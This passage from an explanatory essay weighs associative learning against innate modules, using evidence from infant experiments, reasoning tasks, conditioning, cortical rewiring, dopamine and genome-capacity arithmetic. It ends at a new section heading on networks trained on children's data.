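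Marcus (2007) then found that infants could learn such patterns from speech but not from tones, instrument timbres or animal sounds, unless they had heard the pattern in speech first. This suggested a mechanism specialised for language. But other researchers found that infants could also learn such patterns from pictures of dogs and cats. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and concluded that such learning isn't simply specific to speech.

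Two later studies make it doubtful that the original effect exists. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original syllables on 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, with new syllables suited to many languages. Data from the 650 infants they could analyse gave strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Neither age nor growing up with more than one language made a difference.

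These failures don't prove that infants lack abstract rules, because a baby can know something that its looking times don't show. But they do remove one of the best-known reasons to think that babies have such rules before they could have learned them. Dozens of published studies had supported rule learning too, so a long list of small positive studies is weaker support for statistical learning than it seems.

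### Objects and number

Spelke and Carey, the leading defenders of core knowledge, count object and number among the concepts that infants start with. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that both still treat learning as central to development. The disagreement is over what that learning starts from. *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* draws out a testable consequence. If infants divide the world into domains, they should learn some things faster about one kind of object than another, whereas if they only pick up correlations between features, the kind of object shouldn't matter.

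In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman ran the most famous experiment on infants' knowledge of objects. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped there, as if they knew that a hidden object still exists and is solid. But the screen also moved farther when it seemed to pass through the box. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues found that infants preferred the full swing even without a box, which explains the result without assuming that infants know anything about objects.

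Work on number has a similar history. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and visibly added another. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer at one doll than at two. Some laboratories replicated this result and others could not, and a 2017 meta-analysis found a modest effect overall. The evidence for a rough sense of quantity is somewhat better. Fei Xu and Spelke found that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, which suggests that the ratio between the numbers matters. Véronique Izard and colleagues reported that babies less than five days old, who have had very little chance to learn to match sights and sounds by number, look longer at a display with as many shapes as the sounds they hear, when the choice is between 4 and 12.

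Researchers can't raise a baby without letting it see objects, but they can strictly limit what a chick sees after hatching. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara hatched chicks in the dark, let each become attached to a single object, and made sure that the chicks had never seen one thing hide another. When the object disappeared, the chicks searched behind a screen large enough to conceal it rather than one that was too small. A learner that starts with only its senses and a learning rule should not be able to do this. Chicks walk and feed themselves within hours of hatching, so they may need more innate knowledge than human babies do, but the experiment shows that a brain can start with some grasp of objects.

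Whatever abilities infants start with, they still have much to learn about objects and number. *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* describes studies by Xu and Carey in which infants did not infer from the difference between a toy animal and a toy vehicle that there were two objects until they were between 10 and 12 months old. Nine-month-olds succeeded in a later study when Xu gave each object its own name, so hearing words may be part of how infants learn to do this. Children take much longer to learn exact numbers. Those who can recite "one, two, three, four" typically learn what "one" means, then months later "two", then "three", and grasp how counting works at about three and a half. The rough sense of quantity is too imprecise to distinguish seven from eight, and infants can keep track of only about three or four objects at once. Carey argues that children build the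 concept of seven by combining these abilities with the counting routine that adults teach them. Evidence from speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without exact number words, supports her view. They can match a row of objects in front of them one for one, but make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were.

### Learning a word at once

In 1978, Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced a new word to three- and four-year-olds as if in passing. A teacher pointed to a blue tray and an olive green one and asked a child to bring "the chromium one, not the blue one". Weeks later, after very few further encounters with the word, about half the children had learned something about it, often just that it named a colour. Psychologists call this ability fast mapping, and it seems at odds with a mechanism that builds up links over many trials.

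Associative learning can account for the speed, since a high learning rate is enough to produce it. It is harder to explain how the child knew which link to form. "Chromium" might have meant the tray, its shape or the act of fetching. The sentence helped a good deal by contrasting the word with "blue", and a child who already has a word for one tray can infer that the new word belongs to the other. That inference doesn't require a human mind. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported in 2004 that Rico, a border collie who knew the names of about 200 toys, usually fetched the one unfamiliar toy when he heard an unfamiliar name. A month later he still remembered about half of these names.

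Lori Markson and Paul Bloom tested whether fast mapping belongs to a special system for words. They told children and adults that one unfamiliar object was a "koba" and that another was a present from the experimenter's uncle. A month later, participants remembered which object came from the uncle about as well as they remembered which was the koba. They were much worse at remembering where a sticker went on an object. So fast mapping works for some kinds of information besides words, but not all.

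The first guess is also only a small part of learning a word. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found that two-year-olds were good at picking out the object that went with a new name, but had mostly forgotten the name five minutes later. Carey herself describes fast mapping as the start of a long process, in which the child works out over months how "chromium" differs from "green". The first guess depends on context and what the child already knows, but the slow part looks much more like gradual associative learning. Neural networks can now learn some words from a single example, which makes it even harder to argue that learning this way needs innate machinery.

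### Four cards

Adults can follow instructions, so experimenters can test their reasoning directly. In 1966 Peter Wason, a British psychologist, devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, D, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other."

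The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows an even number behind a consonant. In early experiments with 128 adults, only 4 per cent chose A and 7. Most chose A and 4, or just A.

This is a problem for the view that the mind has a general logic module that works on the form of a sentence whatever its content. Defenders of a language of thought can reply that nearly everybody turns over the A, which takes one simple inference, and that choosing the 7 takes a longer chain of inferences. But the usual mistake also has an associative explanation. Jonathan Evans noticed that people tend to pick the cards the rule mentions. If the rule becomes "If there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 4 on the other", most people still choose A and 4, which is now correct.

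People do far better if the rule is about behaviour. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule "If a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19". Each of the four cards stood for a drinker, with the drink on one side and the age on the other. Of the 40 students, 29 correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though none had solved the version with letters and numbers, which has the same logic.

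Familiarity could explain this, because the students knew the drinking laws. Cosmides therefore invented a tribe in which a man may eat cassava root, a prized food, only if he has a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of her subjects solved this unfamiliar problem, compared with about a quarter or less when the rule in the same story only described who eats what. She also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". The logically correct answer is now to check the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. About 70 per cent instead checked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, the two who might be cheating. She took this as evidence of an evolved module for detecting cheats.

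Her experiment refutes the idea that people simply recall familiar cases. It doesn't show that evolution supplied the ability, because adults could have learned it from breaking and enforcing thousands of rules since childhood. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general schema for permission. In their experiments, 61 per cent of people solved a version with no cheating or story ("If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P"), compared with 19 per cent for an ordinary abstract rule. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, although breaking them cheats nobody. Cosmides and Tooby responded by proposing another module for hazards. That is possible, but a theory is hard to refute if it adds a module for each new kind of rule that people reason about well.

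Fodor objected that the two versions are different tasks. People looking for underage drinkers take the rule for granted and check who has broken it, while people given Wason's cards have to decide whether the rule is true. That difference alone could explain why performance differs.

In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed a different explanation, that people reason like statisticians. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 50 ate tripe and 100 are ill, and the rule to test is "If a person ate tripe, the person is ill". If eating tripe has nothing to do with illness, 5 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the well ate it. If the rule is true, all 50 tripe eaters are ill, so half of the ill ate tripe and none of the well did. The chance that an ill person ate tripe therefore differs by 45 percentage points between the two cases, while the chance for a well person differs by only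 5. Asking an ill person, which is equivalent to turning over the 4, is therefore the better test. People who choose A and 4 may be using a habit that works when most things are rare, even though it gives the wrong answer in the card task.

This account is the easiest for associationists to accept, but it describes what people calculate without explaining how they came to do so. Children are again the most useful subjects. Paul Harris and María Núñez found that three- and four-year-olds could pick out a picture of a child breaking a rule such as "If Sally paints, she must wear an apron", but struggled when the same sentence merely described what Sally does. Cosmides can interpret this as early specialisation. But parents give small children many rules of this type, and nobody has measured whether those rules are enough to teach the skill.

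### Conditioning by reasoning

Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued in 2009 that associative learning does not explain even human conditioning, which might seem the one thing it certainly explains. In their view, people learn the relation between a tone and a shock by conscious reasoning, and what they learn is a proposition such as "the tone causes the shock". They also argued that there is no good evidence of automatic links.

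Two findings about instructions support their case. People sweat at a signal after an experimenter tells them that a shock will follow it, even if the two have never been paired. Instructions also change blocking, in which knowing that one cue predicts an outcome reduces learning about a second cue presented with it. Suppose that food A causes a rash, and that A and B together cause the same rash. If people know that two harmful foods would cause a worse rash, they can infer that B is harmless. Without that knowledge they can't be sure, because A alone may already cause the worst rash possible. Lovibond and colleagues found that blocking was stronger when people had this information, which the Rescorla-Wagner equation has no term for.

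McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, reply that humans learn both by association and by reasoning with propositions. They begin with the sea slug *Aplysia*, which shows blocking and most other standard conditioning effects. Neuroscientists have traced its learning to changes in the connections between sensory and motor neurons, so propositions aren't needed to explain it. It would be surprising if evolution had removed this mechanism from every other animal.

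To find associative learning in people, McLaren and colleagues look for cases in which links and reasoning predict different behaviour. The best case comes from Pierre Perruchet. A tone sounds, and half the time a puff of air to the eye follows. After several puffs in a row, people say that another is less likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. An error-correcting learner would expect another puff more strongly. With a link of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.3, three puffs in a row raise the link to 0.83, and three tones without a puff lower it to 0.17. People's blinking fits this pattern. They blink more after a run of puffs, even though that is when they least expect another. Critics suggest that repeated puffs may simply make the eye more sensitive, which would require no learning about the tone, and this explanation is hard to rule out completely.

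McLaren and colleagues also tried to keep people from reasoning. Volunteers pressed a key as quickly as possible when one of two circles filled in. The experimenters did not tell them that the next circle was partly predictable. If the last two had been on the same side, the next was on the left two times in three, and if they had differed, it was usually on the right. A coloured square gave another clue. The volunteers had little opportunity to work out which clue to credit, but they learned the sequence, and the two clues competed for learning as an error-correction rule predicts.

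They therefore have a good case that people form associative links. But they accept that people also test hypotheses and apply rules, so their position does not support the view that associations explain the whole mind. Neither side explains where the ability to reason comes from. An associationist could still hold that the brain acquires that ability by adjusting connections, and no experiment on educated adults can rule this out.

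### Who learns well and who reasons well

If associative learning underlies intelligence, people who are good at it might also be expected to do well on intelligence tests. *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2009) tested 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge. The students had to learn 30 pairs of words. In a harder task, each of ten words led to one of three others, depending on which key the student pressed. The researchers measured general intelligence by what scores in abstract, verbal and spatial reasoning had in common.

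Learning correlated with intelligence at 0.45, almost as strongly as working memory (0.48) and more strongly than processing speed (0.38). Each of the three predicted intelligence independently of the others, and together they accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in intelligence between students. Learning alone, with its correlation of 0.45, accounted for about 20 per cent.

However, these students were deliberately memorising words, probably with the help of images, stories and other tricks. Kaufman and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to implicit learning, in which people pick up a pattern by exposure without noticing it. Implicit learning is closer to what associationists have in mind, and McLaren and colleagues conclude that it is unrelated to intelligence. But tests of implicit learning give rather inconsistent scores, which could hide a weak relationship. A more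 basic problem is that if everybody's learning rule worked equally well, it would explain none of the differences between people, even if it had produced everything they can do.

The relationship seems to change with age as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2011) tested 115 Chinese children and found that associative learning predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at age 7 but not at 10 or 13, when working memory mattered more. In *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence*, Tamez, Myerson and Hale studied adults aged 30 to 80. Their data fit a model in which working memory affects fluid intelligence through associative learning.

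Following the same children over time might show whether associative learning improves reasoning or the other way around. Xuezhu Ren and colleagues (*Intelligence*, 2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren once a year from fourth to sixth grade. In the main task, children learned chains that led from an abstract picture to a letter and then to another picture (Petrova, 2026, *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence*). Children who learned better than usual for them in one year tended to reason better than expected the next year, and those who reasoned better than usual for them tended to learn better than expected the next year. Ren and colleagues concluded that the two abilities strengthen each other.

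Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, doubt Ren and colleagues' claim that associative learning and reasoning strengthen each other. They could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. Only the type of model that Ren and colleagues had used suggested that one ability boosts the other, and even then the effect of reasoning on later learning wasn't significant. They also ran the analysis backwards in time. A real effect should then change sign, but the estimate stayed positive, which points to a statistical artefact. A model with no direct influence in either direction fitted the data just as well. To settle the question, researchers would need an experiment that trains children in associative learning and then tests whether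 their reasoning improves.

### Thinking skills as inventions

Heyes offers a way to accept much of this evidence without a large stock of evolved modules. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds are cultural inventions that children acquire from other people. She compares them to reading, which is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for it, yet practised readers recognise words quickly and automatically. In her view, humans differ genetically from other apes mostly in having stronger general learning and memory, more friendly and cooperative motives, and a tendency from birth to attend to faces and voices. Most evolved specialisation would then lie in perception, attention and motivation, which affect what a baby learns about but not how it learns.

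Heyes's clearest example is imitation. She thinks babies learn by association to match an adult's facial gestures with their own, for instance when adults copy their faces or when they look in a mirror. Without such learning, the match seems to require an innate mechanism, because a baby can see an adult stick out a tongue but can't see its own. If Heyes is right, newborns should not imitate. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found no imitation of any gesture. Andrew Meltzoff, who first reported imitation in newborns in the 1970s, disputes their methods.

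Some of the best evidence on the rest of the theory comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, after schools brought them together. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that adults from the first group of signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and often failed to predict what a person with a false belief would do. Younger signers, who had more such signs, did better. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more of these signs. This is what we would expect if Heyes is right that people acquire their understanding of other minds through language.

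The language itself is harder for her to explain, because the first children had no adult grammar to copy. They still produced signs in a fairly regular order, which suggests that children contribute something of their own to grammar. But the early language lacked much of the structure it has now, and each new group of young children added more. If children were born with a fully formed grammar, it should not have taken several groups of them to produce that structure.

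## Evidence from the brain

If one mechanism learns everything, the tissue that learns should look much the same throughout the brain, and one region should be able to take over another's job. If natural selection built many separate devices, the regions should differ and be hard to replace. Three kinds of evidence bear on these predictions, and each has a limit. Damage that destroys an ability shows that the ability depended on the damaged region, but the region may have acquired its role by learning. Feeding a region signals from a different sense shows what the region can come to do, which may be more than it normally does. Recording a region's activity shows that it responds during a task, but not that the task depends on it.

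### A repeated circuit

The neocortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and people rely on it for perception, planning and language. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it repeats one basic circuit throughout. In the 1950s he had found that the cells in a narrow column running from the surface of a cat's cortex to its base respond to the same kind of touch. He argued that every column does the same sort of work, and that an area is visual or motor only because of its connections. A count published in 1980 seemed to confirm this. In species from mice to humans, every narrow strip of cortex had about 110 neurons, except in the primary visual cortex of primates, where strips had more than twice as many.

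Later counts found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold between primate species. Motor cortex also almost lacks a layer that is thick in visual cortex. The cortex is therefore uniform, but only approximately. This uniformity is also ambiguous evidence for general-purpose learning, because evolution often makes new structures by copying and modifying old ones, so specialised circuits with a common ancestor would look alike too.

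Human brains also fit the pattern of other primates. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons by dissolving brains into a suspension of cell nuclei. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the trend across other primates predicts about 93 billion for a brain of that weight. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only about 12 billion. This is consistent with Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that humans have more capacity rather than a new kind of mind. But long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, roughly twice as many as humans, so the number of neurons alone can't explain human intelligence.

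### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested whether a brain region's input determines what it becomes. In one-day-old ferrets, they cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex, and destroyed a midbrain structure that normally receives fibres from the eyes. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals through its own unaltered connections.

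When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at various angles. In normal visual cortex, each cell prefers lines at a certain angle, and cells with similar preferences sit together in patches, which meet at points called pinwheels. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex, and they also formed patches and pinwheels. The sideways connections within the cortex had changed too. A small injection of dye revealed about 12 clusters of connected cells, the same as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex. But the patches were larger and less regular than in normal visual cortex, and there were only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5.

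The same laboratory found that ferrets could use these signals. Animals rewired on one side of the brain learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light could reach the cortex only by the new route, they still responded to it as a light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely impaired their response to those lights but not to sounds. Their vision through this route was less sharp than normal.

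Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the auditory cortex had taken on a new kind of work. Detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, and the original researchers had suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals arrive. If they were right, much of what Mountcastle claimed is true, at least for those areas. But Makin and Krakauer are right that the result is limited, because the experiment exchanged one sense for another between two similar regions. It is still unclear whether the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, would have developed the same map.

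### Visual cortex without vision

In people who have been blind from early in life, touch, sound and even grammar activate the "visual" cortex. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two very different patterns. In the first, a region does its usual task with information from another sense. For example, the area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, and areas that respond most to faces in sighted people respond to faces that blind people touch. People who think brain regions are specialised would expect this pattern.

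In the other pattern, the visual cortex of blind people is active during tasks that have little to do with vision. It responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder sums, and people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammar tests. These responses are also stronger in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults. A general learner that receives language signals instead of visual ones might well develop this way.

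Most of this evidence comes from recordings of brain activity. *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* warns that overlapping activity doesn't show what information a region holds or what role it plays. Some experimenters have therefore disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. In one study, this doubled blind readers' braille errors. Makin and Krakauer reply that the pulses also affect other regions. They also suspect that much of the activity comes from connections that are weak in sighted people and that blindness merely strengthens. Xiao and colleagues answer that stronger connections alone don't seem to explain why the responses depend on grammar and difficulty.

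Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth. The children could see something immediately and were fooled by visual illusions, which should not have happened if language or touch had completely taken over their visual cortex.

Experiments on deaf cats are more decisive because researchers can switch a region off by cooling it. When they cooled an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds, cats deafened at eight days old could no longer locate objects by sight on one side. Cooling the same area did not affect vision in hearing cats, so in the deaf cats it had switched from locating sounds to locating objects by sight. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, so the ferret result, which required surgery, may not reflect what happens when a sense is missing.

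### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, combined the evidence from cortical uniformity, the ferrets and blind people into a general theory of the brain. A universal learning machine starts with a learning algorithm, a measure of success and a prior (an initial preference among the programs it might learn), and it learns everything else. Cannell accepts that the brain also has a small library of innate circuits, but he expects the prior to contain far less information than the brain eventually learns.

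In his account, the cortex consists of general-purpose modules that become visual or auditory depending on the data they receive. The amygdala and related structures supply the first measure of success. A baby, for example, starts with simple taste preferences, which experience can refine until the adult enjoys coffee. The hippocampus stores recent experience. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act somewhat like a computer's processor by controlling which module's output goes where.

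Cannell argues that the basal ganglia, which help animals choose between movements, can also choose between mental steps, and that this is how simple learning leads to reasoning. To compare two sounds, for instance, a person has to hold one in memory and send both to whatever part of the brain compares them. If rewards can train the brain to make one such choice, they can train it to make a series of them, which amounts to a small program.

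Cannell supports this with human echolocation. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and scans show that they process the echoes largely in visual cortex. The skill needs precise cooperation between hearing, movement and spatial judgement. He concludes that the brain can learn to reorganise many of its parts for a new purpose, which is more than strengthening links between neighbouring cells.

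Cannell called the rewiring evidence decisive against evolved modules in the cortex. That is too strong, because the ferret experiments show that input matters a great deal but did not test the proposed routing system. He also estimated that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind is cultural. Even if that is roughly right, the amount of information is a poor measure of its influence. The rule "connect illness to tastes and not to sounds" takes very few bits, but it affects what a rat learns for the rest of its life.

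### Fixed places and lasting damage

Readers of Cannell's essay objected that specialised regions lie in much the same places in everyone's brain. A universal learner can produce this layout if its inputs always arrive at the same points, since the region nearest the fibres from the eyes will usually become visual.

A skill can have a consistent location in the brain without having an evolved module. Reading is too recent to have one, yet a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words in nearly all readers. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The area's connections at five predicted where the response to words would appear, which suggests that existing wiring determined the location of the learned skill. *The reading brain* notes that braille activates the same area in blind readers, perhaps because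 the area's connections to the language system suit it to reading.

Faces are a harder case because natural selection had plenty of time to work on them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, cites evidence that monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces the first time they saw them. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not prefer to look at them, and developed brain areas for other categories but none for faces. Experience therefore seems necessary for a face area to develop, whether or not monkeys have an innate interest in faces.

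Zador also points out that people who lose the brain's face area never fully recover the ability to recognise faces. Cannell answers that destroying hardware also destroys any software it has learned. That explains the loss but not why it is permanent, because a general learner should be able to relearn the skill in another part of the cortex. Adults may have too little spare or adaptable cortex for that, so damage around birth is the better test.

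Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who suffer a stroke around birth have lifelong disabilities. Some with damage to the left hemisphere develop normal language, using the matching areas of the right hemisphere. But those areas already help with language in healthy people, so language moves to the region most like the damaged one. This is good evidence that pieces of cortex are not interchangeable. The whole cortex could still use one learning rule, applied to regions that start with different connections.

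### What fits in a genome

Zador's main argument is that newborn animals can do things they have had almost no time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch.

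Cannell accepts that older parts of the brain, especially the brainstem, contain innate programs for movement. He adds that rabbits depend on the cortex for movement much less than large primates do. The colt's abilities show that genes can specify complex behaviour in some detail, but they are weak evidence about how people acquire language or logic, because human babies are unusually helpless.

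How much of the brain's wiring genes can specify depends partly on how much information the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, start with a tiny worm that has 302 neurons. A table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 90,000 bits if each entry is yes or no. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, each carrying two bits because there are four possible letters, so it could store the table about 2,000 times over.

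The human cortex has more than 10 billion neurons. Suppose each makes 10,000 connections. Picking one target out of 10 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. The full list then needs

10¹⁰ neurons × 10⁴ connections × 33 bits ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. A list of the connections in the cortex would take some 400 terabytes, about 550,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one. They have to provide rules, such as "connect to your neighbours" or "connect to cells that carry this chemical marker".

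Cannell thinks this limit favours a universal learner, because simple instructions that repeat one module save space. But genetic instructions can also encode specific knowledge. Even if only 1 per cent of the genome influenced how the brain is wired, that would be 60 million bits, enough for many biases about what to notice, fear and connect.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with artificial networks. They trained one network on a task, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of each connection in the larger network from labels on the two units it joined. They repeated the cycle until the small network could generate a large one that did the task well before being trained.

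| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network gets 10 per cent right on either task. A few thousand numbers can therefore hold most of what a network with hundreds of thousands of connections needs for a specific skill. But this initial skill did not speed up later learning, and the network that could recognise digits from the start learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started untrained. Early layers taken from the photograph task did help with pictures of house numbers.

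The experiment counters the claim that a small genome can't contain much knowledge. It doesn't show how much knowledge the human genome contains, and its greatest compression was about 500 times less than the cortex would need. Zador has established that a strong innate bias is possible, and some animals, such as the deer mice, have one. The arithmetic is consistent with both views of human reasoning.

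### Language and reasoning

Brain research supports at least one part of Fodor's theory, the separation of thought from spoken languages such as English. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words, then give the same person other tasks. The language areas respond strongly to speech and writing, but hardly at all to arithmetic, memory exercises or most logic problems. Many of those tasks activate different regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, called the multiple-demand network because it responds to difficult tasks of many kinds.

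Brain damage can destroy the ability to use word order in sentences while sparing a similar ability in arithmetic. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe damage to their language areas. The men had great difficulty distinguishing sentences such as "the man killed the lion" and "the lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets inside brackets.

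This counts against the idea that adults reason by silently talking to themselves, and makes it harder to attribute all human intelligence to language, as Macphail did. But these men had spoken normally for decades before they fell ill, so language may have been essential while they were learning to reason. The separation between language and reasoning also doesn't show that a module for reasoning evolved. General learners can develop specialised parts, and a network that works on sums, puzzles and memory tasks is fairly domain-general.

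### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence that brains correct errors according to the conditioning equations comes from dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain cells release widely across the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning with recordings from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice after a signal. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the monkey has fully learned what the signal means. The prediction error is the reward now, plus the value of what comes next, minus the value already expected.

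| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of activity |
| Signal appears | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of activity |
| Juice arrives after the signal | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| No juice after the signal | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause in activity |

Recordings alone couldn't show that dopamine cells cause learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this with blocking. They artificially activated rats' dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived, creating a false error signal. This signal caused the rats to learn about the added cue, even though the familiar cue would normally have blocked that learning.

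Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues in San Francisco think dopamine has a different function. In their theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back to see what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds in 20 of 1,000 moments, and 10 rewards occur, all just after a tone. Every reward followed a tone, although tones are present only 2 per cent of the time, so the tone is probably a cause. To forecast rewards, the animal can multiply the share of rewards that followed a tone by the number of rewards, then divide by the number of tones. That gives 1 × 10/20, or a 50 per cent chance of reward after a tone. Looking back saves effort because rewards are much rarer than possible cues.

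Huijeong Jeong and others in the group reported in 2022 that when mice received sugar water at random times, their dopamine response to it grew with experience. A simple prediction-error account predicts no growth, since the mice should gradually come to expect sugar in that place. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which they gave mice extra rewards between trials. This weakened the dopamine response to the original cue, but much less if a different cue came before the extra rewards. Temporal-difference learning predicts that difference, provided the model includes the time between trials. The retrospective theory has trouble explaining it, because the extra rewards come without the original cue in both cases.

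Namboodiri's group has also found that the spacing of rewards affects learning more than their number. Dennis Burke and colleagues gave some mice a tone paired with sugar water about once a minute and others about once every ten minutes. The second group needed roughly a tenth as many pairings to learn the association, so both groups learned about the same amount per hour. This resembles the pigeon results that Gallistel used to argue against associative learning.

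An error-correction rule can reproduce the result if its learning rate grows in proportion to the wait. Sixty trials in an hour at a rate of 0.01 close 45 per cent of the gap between what the mouse expects and what it gets, and six trials at a rate of 0.1 close 47 per cent. But the mouse then needs some way to track the time between rewards and adjust its learning rate, which Rescorla and Wagner's original equation does not provide. It would still be learning a link, but by a more complicated process than they described.

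### Can the brain do backpropagation?

Dopamine-based conditioning also differs from backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks. Dopamine carries roughly the same signal to huge numbers of cells, whereas backpropagation gives each hidden unit its own share of the error, which depends on the strength of the unit's outgoing connections. A real neuron has no obvious way to get information about those strengths, because they depend partly on the cells at the other end, and signals normally travel only outward along its output fibre.

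Separate feedback fibres could carry the errors, but they would seem to need the same strengths as the forward connections. However, in 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that networks could learn simple tasks even when the errors travelled back through fixed, random connections, because the forward connections gradually adapted to the feedback. The method did much worse on large sets of photographs. Other theories rely on the shape of the main neurons in the cortex. These neurons receive many of their feedback signals on long branches near the cortex's surface, and could keep those signals separate from other input.

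Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues provided the most direct evidence for such theories. They let mice rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only the activity of eight to ten chosen neurons. More activity in half of these neurons turned the pattern towards the target, and more in the other half turned it away. As the mice learned, the outer branches of the neurons in the two groups received signals about success and error with opposite signs, and interfering with those signals disrupted learning. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons could not have directed one to become more active and its neighbour less active.

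This shows that cortical cells can receive individual teaching signals, but many learning methods besides backpropagation use such signals. As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated in a living brain that errors pass back accurately through several layers of cells, and some researchers doubt that the brain would benefit from passing errors back this way.

In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues described a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it visits a river. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it still smells the fish. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less smell next time. In their alternative, the network's activity first settles into a state that fits what the bear has just sensed, and the connections then change to match that state, so the bear still expects the smell. In simulations,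 this method often learned faster than backpropagation when examples came one at a time, as they do for animals. If brains work this way, they use a general learning rule that differs from the one used to train today's AI systems, and may therefore need fewer examples.

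## Networks trained on a child's share of data

Whatever learning rule the brain uses, researchers can test whether a general learner could learn what a child learns by training a network on roughly the same experience. The first famous attempt involved English verbs.

### Went, goed, went

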